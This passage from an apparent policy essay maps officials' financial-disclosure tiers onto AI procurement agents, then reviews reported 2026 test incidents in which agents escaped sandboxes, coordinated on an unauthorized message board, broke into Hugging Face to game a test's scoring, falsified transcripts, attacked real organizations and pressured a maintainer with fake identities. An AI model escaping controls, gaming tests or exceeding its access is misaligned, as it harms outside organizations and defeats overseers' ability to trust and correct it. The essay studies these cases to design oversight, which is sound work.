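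An agency could still require a report from the grant reviewer under the function test's catch-all clause, and it has more reason to require one for the scoring agent. A reviewer who sits on one nonprofit's board has a conflict over one applicant, but the agent may score every bid the office receives, so a slight bias toward its developer's partner would affect every competition the partner enters. Chan and colleagues warn that agents could subtly benefit their developers, much as large online platforms favor their own products. IMDA's January version of the framework lists biased vendor selection in procurement among the harms agents can cause. The overseer should therefore know about the partnership even while staff check every score.

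In the third stage, the agent writes the specifications for new computers, and an employee glances at them before they go out. In OGE's example, the contracting officer who does this work must file a confidential report. Scales based on who carries out the final action can understate the importance of this role. In the A0 to A4 scheme, an agent that only drafts text for an employee to issue would be at A1, the second-lowest level, because it cannot itself cause a consequential effect. But the agent can decide the competition before any bids arrive by writing a specification that only one company's computers can meet.

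In the final, hypothetical stage, the agent commits money by itself and decides which products other offices may buy. The function test cannot place it in the public tier, because the line between confidential and public filers depends mainly on grade and pay, and an AI agent has neither. The dispute over Elon Musk's unpaid post exposed the same weakness. The rule for political aides is a better model, since it requires public reports for policy-making work even at low grades. A similar rule could put any agent that commits funds or sets policy in the public tier, however little it costs to run.

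| The agent's work | Closest official | Logged | Reported to an overseer | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files documents | Procurement assistant (no report) | Files opened and changed | Nothing routine | Entry in a list of agents and duties |
| Scores bids that staff re-examine | Grant reviewer (report only under the catch-all clause) | Scores, stated reasons, staff changes | Developer's and operator's stakes, evidence that staff really check | List entry, yearly totals of staff changes |
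| Writes specifications with little review | Contracting officer (confidential report) | Every draft, source and instruction | Instructions, training aims and stakes, before work starts and after any change | List entry, date of the last review |
| Commits funds and sets purchasing policy | Policy-making aide or senior executive (public report) | Every action, including those of other agents it directs | The same report, plus prompt alerts about unusual spending | The report, without security details |

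The overseer should be someone outside the purchasing office, perhaps the agency's inspector general, because that office has a stake in showing that the agent it bought works well. The agency should publish the agent's scoring instructions only after the award, since bidders who saw them during the competition could write their proposals to score well with the agent.

A public report would not make the fourth arrangement wise. Dayos, a software company in another of IMDA's case studies, scores each type of internal IT request on how bad an error would be, whether the action can be undone, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. It needs an engineer's approval for another 30 percent and is not allowed to handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes. An agency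 could use the same criteria to decide that no AI agent should commit public money.

### Approval without real checking

The agent that scores bids falls outside the main test only because staff check its work. If they begin to approve its scores without reading them, it exercises the same unsupervised judgment as a contracting officer.

Supervisors of human employees can stop reading too, but the problem is probably worse with AI agents, which can score bids much faster than anyone can read them. IMDA warns of alert fatigue and of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has usually been right. Feng and colleagues ask how designers can prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" by users who have lost interest. They also conclude that an agent that can earn money on its own poses similar risks to one that needs a single approval to do so. An approval button alone therefore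 cannot count as supervision.

The May 2026 version of IMDA's framework recommends monitoring how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond to it. Suppose one employee approves 120 scores in a day, takes a median of 40 seconds over each, and changes one. If the bids average 60 pages, the employee cannot have read them. A long review time would be weak evidence that the employee had read them, since an employee can leave a bid open while doing something else.

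The override rate is harder to interpret. One change in 120 could mean that nobody is checking or that the agent is very good. To find out, the office could have staff score 100 bids without seeing the agent's scores. If they disagreed with the agent on 12 bids but normally changed only one in 100, they would be dropping most of their disagreements after seeing its answer. Some of that might be reasonable, because the agent's explanation may have persuaded them. The office could settle the question by planting known mistakes, such as a wrong price or an overlooked mandatory requirement, and removing them before any award. Catching 18 of 20 planted mistakes, rather than three, would show that staff are supervising the agent.

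An agency has an incentive to claim that its staff review everything, because the claim keeps the agent in a lower tier. The rule should therefore presume that nobody supervises the agent until the agency produces this kind of evidence. OGE's rules worked roughly like that before 2007. The EU avoids the issue by ignoring human review when it classifies a system.

Staff may object that timing their reviews and planting errors turns oversight of the agent into surveillance of them. The overseer can meet much of this objection by collecting figures for the office as a whole. Managers' complaint is that full review would use up the time the agent was supposed to save. IMDA concedes that continuous human oversight of every agent's work becomes impractical at scale. In that case the agency can check a sample and accept the higher tier's reporting duties, which is more honest than claiming a full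 review it does not carry out.

Even careful approval of single steps can miss a problem because, as OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) explains, each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI describes an internal model that works on its own for very long periods. The company paused access after the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not caught. It restored limited access with a monitor that follows the whole session, can pause it, and alerts the user, who decides whether to continue.

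A specification can go wrong in the same way. The agent might propose a minimum battery life one day, a maximum weight the next and a particular port the day after. An employee could sensibly approve each change, but together they might leave the developer's partner as the only company with a computer that qualifies. The reviewer needs to see the finished specification alongside a list of the companies that can still bid.

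OpenAI tested its monitor by replaying a small set of earlier sessions. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones, but it gives no catch rate. An automated monitor is useful, but it should not count as human supervision. This distinction matters for any regulator who borrows Feng's scale, because the "user" in that scale can be another AI agent. An agent that takes detailed direction from a second agent could have a low autonomy level with no person involved.

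### What the agent's report would contain

An official's report lists his interests, such as the contracting officer's stock in a computer maker, but not his opinions of the company's products. An AI agent normally has no stock or debts, so a literal copy of Form 450 would be blank. Instead, the company that developed the agent and the one that operates it have something to gain.

Ethics law treats some other people's interests, such as a spouse's, as the official's own. An agent's report could similarly treat the developer's and operator's interests as the agent's own, because both parties can influence its decisions.

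| The official reports | The agent's report would give |
|---|---|
| Stock in a company | The developer's and operator's investments in likely bidders, and bidders' investments in them |
| Outside positions | Other customers for whom the operator runs the agent, if they compete for the agency's contracts |
| Sources of income | Commissions or fees that depend on what the agency buys |
| Agreements for future employment | Partnerships or sales under negotiation with a bidder |

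Instructions and training aims fit the precedent less closely. A standing instruction to "prefer suppliers we already use" resembles an order from a superior more than a financial interest. But it can bias a purchase just as owning stock can, and a reviewer who compares it with the agent's duties can spot the problem before it does harm. Training aims matter for the same reason. If the developer trained the model to give answers that customers rated highly, and most of those customers sold computers, the agency would want to know.

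Chan and colleagues describe an "agent card" that could hold most of this information. It covers the underlying system, the particular deployment with its goals, tools and permissions, and the people and companies responsible for it. They also suggest that access should vary, so that one reader sees only totals while another sees identifiable records for a specific investigation. This is close to the difference between public and confidential filing. They cite a financial rule under which the U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission collects identifying information on traders whose transactions exceed a set level.

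A person should sign the report. The penalties for a false disclosure depend on whether the filer acted knowingly and willfully, which a prosecutor can test for an executive at the operating company but not for software. The operator can also file before the agent starts work. A new official may need up to 30 days to collect brokerage statements, but a developer should already know its partnerships and the instructions it wrote.

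The precedent gives much weaker support for reading a model's internal states, whether by examining its computations or by reading the reasoning it writes out as it works. Officials do not have to disclose their thoughts on any ethics form. Supporters of such methods can answer that governments ask about interests only because they cannot read officials' minds, and that a model may acquire aims its developer never intended, which no list of partnerships would reveal. This is a serious safety argument, but it does not rely on the disclosure precedent. The Supreme Court's drug-testing cases are a closer legal parallel than financial disclosure, because the Court tied a more intrusive examination to a specific danger in the job. By that standard, examining the internal states of an agent that commits public money is easier to justify than examining those of one that files documents.

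Logs provide evidence that officials' reports do not contain. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can build AI agents to record their activities automatically and in detail, which human agents do not do. An auditor could take a thousand of the agent's scores and check whether the partner's bids did better than similar bids from other companies. An agency rarely has so many comparable decisions from a human buyer, so it has to infer possible bias from the buyer's investments. The auditor would still need the report of stakes to know which bidders to check.

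Few developers publish this much now. Staufer and colleagues found detailed action records with visible reasoning for ten of the 30 agents, and summarized reasoning for another six. They gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, and only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. The index covers what developers tell the public, so a government agency may well get more by contract, but it would have to ask before buying.

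### Consent

Courts upheld public disclosure requirements partly because officials had chosen public office. An AI agent does not choose its role or consent to anything. If the fairness of compulsory disclosure depends on consent, the precedent might not extend to AI.

The companies do consent, however, and most of the report concerns them. A developer that does not want to reveal its partnership with a computer maker can decline to sell its agent to the purchasing office, just as a person can decline a job as a contracting officer. The officials' rules did not depend entirely on consent either, since they also applied to spouses and to judges appointed before the 1978 act.

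A better-founded worry is the privacy of people who did not agree to be logged. The agent's logs may contain an employee's half-formed questions, a bidder's trade secrets or the name of a supplier's sales representative. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents take over many human activities, information about the agents may amount to information about their users, which governments or deployers could abuse. This is a good reason to keep the full logs with the overseer and publish only totals. Real-time monitoring can protect privacy further by flagging a forbidden action without storing the session. But an auditor looking for bias across a thousand bids needs stored records, so agents that write specifications or spend money would still need logs.

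### Possible privacy interests of AI systems

A harder objection is that monitoring could harm the AI system's own interests, if it has any. In *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025), Long, Sebo and Sims argue that there is a moderately strong tension between safety and welfare, because some safety measures, including surveillance, would raise ethical questions if used on beings whose welfare matters. MINT's *AI Welfare*, a review of recent work, calls this the literature's "sharpest conceptual contribution" and adds that major governance frameworks almost entirely ignore digital minds. In *AI Welfare Risks* (2025), Moret argues that near-future AI systems may have welfare and that restricting their behavior could harm them. On that view, even keeping the agent at the scoring stage might harm it.

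According to a comment in *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact*, the researcher Carl Shulman questioned the tension between AI safety and AI welfare, arguing on a podcast that an AI takeover could be even worse for AI welfare. If he is right, oversight that prevents a takeover may also serve the interests of AI systems. That supports oversight in general, but it does not show that every intrusive measure is necessary, particularly when the risk is a purchasing agent favoring one computer maker rather than a takeover.

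The welfare objection applies mainly to constant monitoring and to reading a model's internal states. Publishing a developer's investments, an operator's commissions or the instructions an agency wrote takes no privacy from the model, because these are facts about people and organizations. An agency cannot settle whether a model has welfare before it buys computers, but it can choose the less intrusive of two methods when both would detect the same bias, as the California Supreme Court required for officials in the Carmel case. Logs could also help an AI system that did have welfare by recording how people treated it.

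### Many copies in different jobs

An official holds one post, or at most a few, but an operator can run hundreds of copies of the same agent. One copy might file documents at the Interior Department while another writes specifications at the Treasury. A single report covering all the copies would be too strict for the first or too lenient for the second.

The officials' rules classify posts, so two people with the same training and finances can be in different tiers. Two copies of a model can be in different tiers for the same reason. Chan and colleagues note that copies of one system can have different tools and behave differently because of their instructions, and they separate facts about the system from facts about the deployment. The developer could file the common facts once, and each agency could add a short report on its own copies. Feng's group proposes "autonomy certificates" that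 are also specific to a deployment. An outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given setting, and the developer would have to renew the certificate if either changed.

Separate reports can still hide the copies' combined influence. Suppose 200 copies each handle 40 small purchases a year, averaging $25,000. Each copy spends $1 million, which may look minor to the agency that uses it, but together they spend $200 million and share any preference for the developer's partner. OGE's limit on sector funds applies to an employee's combined holdings for a similar reason. The thresholds for agents should apply to the combined total for all copies that share a model and an operator. IMDA recommends that each organization issue and track its agents' identities through a central system, but a total for the whole government would need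 a register that covers every agency.

Agents are harder to count when they can create other agents. The agent that writes specifications might start a copy of itself to do the market research, then shut it down an hour later. In 2024 Chan and colleagues observed that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created another. IMDA advises that authority should generally be non-transferable. If an agency allows delegation, the original agent's tier should cover everything the helper does. Otherwise an operator could divide a specification writer's job until no part of it seemed to require judgment.

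### Roles that change within a task

An official's duties usually change over months, so a rule can count days, as the rule for acting executives does. An AI agent can go from summarizing old contracts to drafting a new specification within a minute. Staufer and colleagues found that a single chat product can operate at autonomy level L1 in ordinary conversation and between L3 and L5 during extended research, and that users may not anticipate when a request triggers real-world actions. Business agents often have little autonomy while an employee designs them and much more once they start responding to events.

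A count of days is useless at that speed. The agency could instead classify the agent by the most consequential action its permissions allow. An agent that can issue specifications would then file as a specification writer, even if it mostly writes summaries. This could make the tiers meaningless, as overly broad disclosure categories can in California, because a general-purpose assistant with access to every system would always be in the top tier.

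But the agency controls those permissions and can narrow them more easily than it can rewrite a person's job. IMDA recommends granting authority for a limited time or a single session, setting a procedure for granting more, and recording the capacity in which an agent acts. The purchasing office could keep the agent in a low tier for routine work and give it permission, for one afternoon, to write a specification. The grant would trigger the fuller log and notify the overseer. If the office made such grants every day, the overseer could treat the agent as a permanent specification writer.

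Classifying an agent by its permissions assumes that those permissions limit what it does in practice. OpenAI's long-running model sometimes acted outside the limits OpenAI had set, and a report based on those limits would not have covered those actions.

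## AI agents that acted outside their assigned tasks in 2026

Disclosure tiers for officials are based on the assumption that power comes from position. A factory inspector can stop a discharge only while he holds the job, so a list of posts is a reasonable guide to whom to watch. The AI agents that broke into real organizations' computers during tests in 2026 had no authority to do so, and their assignments gave little indication of what they could do.

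### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that only a few employees used, could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI ran them as agents on practice problems, with some safeguards disabled, in an environment it had tried to seal off from the internet. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents began getting around those controls on July 8. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

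OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behavior. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, although OpenAI had intended to isolate them from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to carry out. The researchers concluded that the main aim was to learn how OpenAI scored the test so they could cheat on it. Many of the test's 898 problems may have been impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the problems that agents discussed on the board.

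One agent on the message board, whose own task was an ordinary test problem, issued about a tenth of all work assignments there while it was active. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to this agent. OpenAI had given it no authority over the others, so a list of roles would not have distinguished it from an agent that never found the board.

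### Anthropic's and AISI's test runs

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems in six of 141,006 runs. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open. One older model continued after concluding in its written reasoning that the target was real, while a newer research model stopped when it found similar evidence.

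The first search missed some records. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found unsanctioned behavior in its own tests in late July. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

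Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 acted outside its assigned task in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35. The other five models never did so in 44 runs. The runs were not fully independent because some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

AISI and Anthropic published further findings on October 23. Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the transcript, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. AISI repeatedly told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person unconnected with the test, but this did not reduce the attack rate, even though the model agreed, when asked, that the attack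 would be harmful, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

The reports establish that the agents took these actions without any instruction to attack a real organization. The agents' aims are less certain, because investigators inferred them from messages and written reasoning. The reports also cannot show how often deployed agents behave this way, since all these cases happened in tests with safeguards off.

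### Capability that exceeded position

The disclosure rules for officials would not have singled out any of these agents for scrutiny. The rank test could not apply to them, and the function test would have excluded them because they awarded no contracts and regulated nobody. A classification by permissions would have put OpenAI's agents near the bottom, because they could fetch approved software but had no direct internet access. They would have rated high on autonomy, since nobody approved each step, but the tens of thousands of agents in OpenAI's tests would all have received the same rating, and most of them never joined the board.

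OpenAI's own monitoring had a similar gap. The company acknowledges that its automated checks of models' written reasoning had concentrated on agents that wrote code for it rather than on research runs.

Position-based tiers could have covered all the break-ins with a different list of positions. Carrying out practice cyberattacks with safeguards off is a sensitive assignment, much as carrying a gun was at the Customs Service, and a regulator could put every such test in the top tier. In May, however, an OpenAI agent tried to get past network controls during training. Its task was to complete a spreadsheet, so the revised list would not have covered it.

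The cases also differ in how much the models' capability mattered. Anthropic's models used an open connection and basic techniques, and the company considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell counts OpenAI's case among events in which people have already lost control of AI systems. Both descriptions are reasonable, because OpenAI's agents had to defeat controls that Anthropic's models never faced.

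### Grading by access or by capability

A regulator could instead grade agents by their access or their capabilities. No regulator applied either method to these tests, so the last two columns of this table are inferences.

| Tests | Internet access | Grading by access | Grading by capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked, but agents got through | Would have missed the risk | Would probably have marked both models |
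| Anthropic | Blocked on paper, open in fact | Would have worked only if someone had checked the connection | Would have marked Mythos 5, but perhaps not the older models |
| AISI | Open on purpose | Would have marked every run | Would have marked Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |

Grading agents by access takes fewer resources, but the grade has to be based on the access an agent actually has. Anthropic lists checking every connection before a test among the steps that could have prevented its incidents. Such a check does not help when an agent creates its own access, as OpenAI's did.

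Grading by capability handles that problem better, but the break-ins happened during the tests meant to measure capability. A regulator would have to presume that a new model is highly capable until tests show otherwise. The regulator could base that presumption on a compute threshold, but the threshold would not show which of a model's many runs needed watching.

A grade also has to change how people run the model. Anthropic had already restricted Mythos 5 to selected cybersecurity partners, yet AISI ran it with open internet access and no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time. AISI admits it had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough.

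A model's capability grade also doesn't measure its tendency to misuse that capability. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the software and instructions it uses for customers could cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, but the model's grade would be the same with or without them. The closest scrutiny should therefore go to runs that combine a highly capable model with live access or disabled safeguards. This rule would have covered both OpenAI's July tests and AISI's.

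### Three layers of oversight

The criminal conflict-of-interest statute covers federal employees even if they file no disclosure report, and inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, can investigate an employee at any grade after a complaint or another warning sign. AI oversight could add similar layers to its disclosure tiers, so that an agent placed in the wrong tier would still be subject to oversight.

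The basic layer would be a record of every agent's actions and a rule that holds the company running an agent responsible when the agent acts outside its task. The rule has to apply to the company because the threat of prison cannot deter software. AISI's October experiment suggests that telling a model about the harm may not stop it either.

Records can reveal a problem before anyone outside notices it. On November 18, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient. The agent never ran them, so there was no victim to report the problem. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions.

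Someone has to read the records, and agents must not be able to alter them. Anthropic had transcripts of the January breach for months before it discovered the breach in August. In the OpenAI case, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts the researchers evaluated. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may concern different records, but either way the company should keep a separate copy that the agent cannot reach.

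The middle tier would require fuller disclosure for sensitive roles and access. Before a test with safeguards off, the developer could tell an overseer which model it will use, what the agents can reach, who checked that access, and who can stop the run. The overseer might have asked Anthropic for evidence that its agents could not reach the internet, and asked AISI why an agent needed access to the whole internet.

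### Acting on warning signs

The investigative layer matters most in OpenAI's case, because staff had several warnings. Around May 26, 46 days before the break-in began, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On June 27 an alert led responders to the cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised them that they did not have to stop it. On July 5 responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs the company missed or failed to act on.

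A rule that required a pause and a full investigation after the June alert would probably have prevented the July break-in. This is an inference, and the agents still found another way out after OpenAI responded on July 5. AISI's experience is more encouraging because it ended its runs within an hour of a security alert, though the agents had been acting out of bounds for up to three days.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of written reasoning and aims to cover all work in which a model can use tools. It expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot rule out a serious problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI claims that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim in hindsight, and the outside researchers did not check it.

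Those researchers had much weaker powers than an inspector general, who has a legal right to an agency's records. They worked at OpenAI for six days, and OpenAI could remove nonpublic information from their report. Their assignment also excluded the earlier training incidents and the company's own investigation, so the evidence about missed warnings comes mainly from OpenAI. Jackson and Ford (2026) called the limits of the investigation "terrifying" in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*.

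Two of the three researchers work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers, including faked results and escapes from tests. METR wants outsiders to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with permission to run the models and study their training data. Painter (2026) said in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done.

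CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that since October six METR employees have had access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff. They may publish without approval, apart from limited redactions of information such as customer data. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was still written under the older terms. The reviewers saw only the company's report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. The new arrangement comes closer to an inspector general's access, but it still depends on the company's consent.

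### The cost in burden and privacy

In its second search, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had its own model, Claude, review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. At one minute each, reviewing those by hand would have taken about 153,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 75 people. The search found the four known breaches again and no others as serious. This is some evidence that automated review works, but four cases are too few to show how many breaches it would miss. An outside reviewer, preferably using another developer's model, could test the method by planting examples of breaches.

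Automated records are practical for every agent, while close human review has to be selective. AISI could have had staff follow its 122 runs, but OpenAI could not have done this for tens of thousands of agents, so it needed automated alerts and people with the authority to stop the tests. A tier based only on capability would require a lot of review because it would cover every routine coding session with a powerful model. Adding access and disabled safeguards to the criteria would greatly reduce the number of sessions covered.

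Disclosure poses the least risk to privacy in testing, where most transcripts should contain invented scenarios and practice problems, but the break-ins brought outsiders' information into the records. In one of Anthropic's cases, the model reached several hundred rows of a company's live data. Anthropic planned to publish one lightly redacted transcript but withheld the others for the time being to protect the affected organizations. An overseer should see the full transcripts and the public should see a summary, as with a purchasing agent's logs.

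Deployed agents' records also contain customers' private information. Companies could encrypt those records, keep them for a limited time, and open one in full only after a specific warning. But if nobody noticed a breach before the records expired, investigators could lose the evidence. Anthropic found its January breach only because it still had the transcripts in August.
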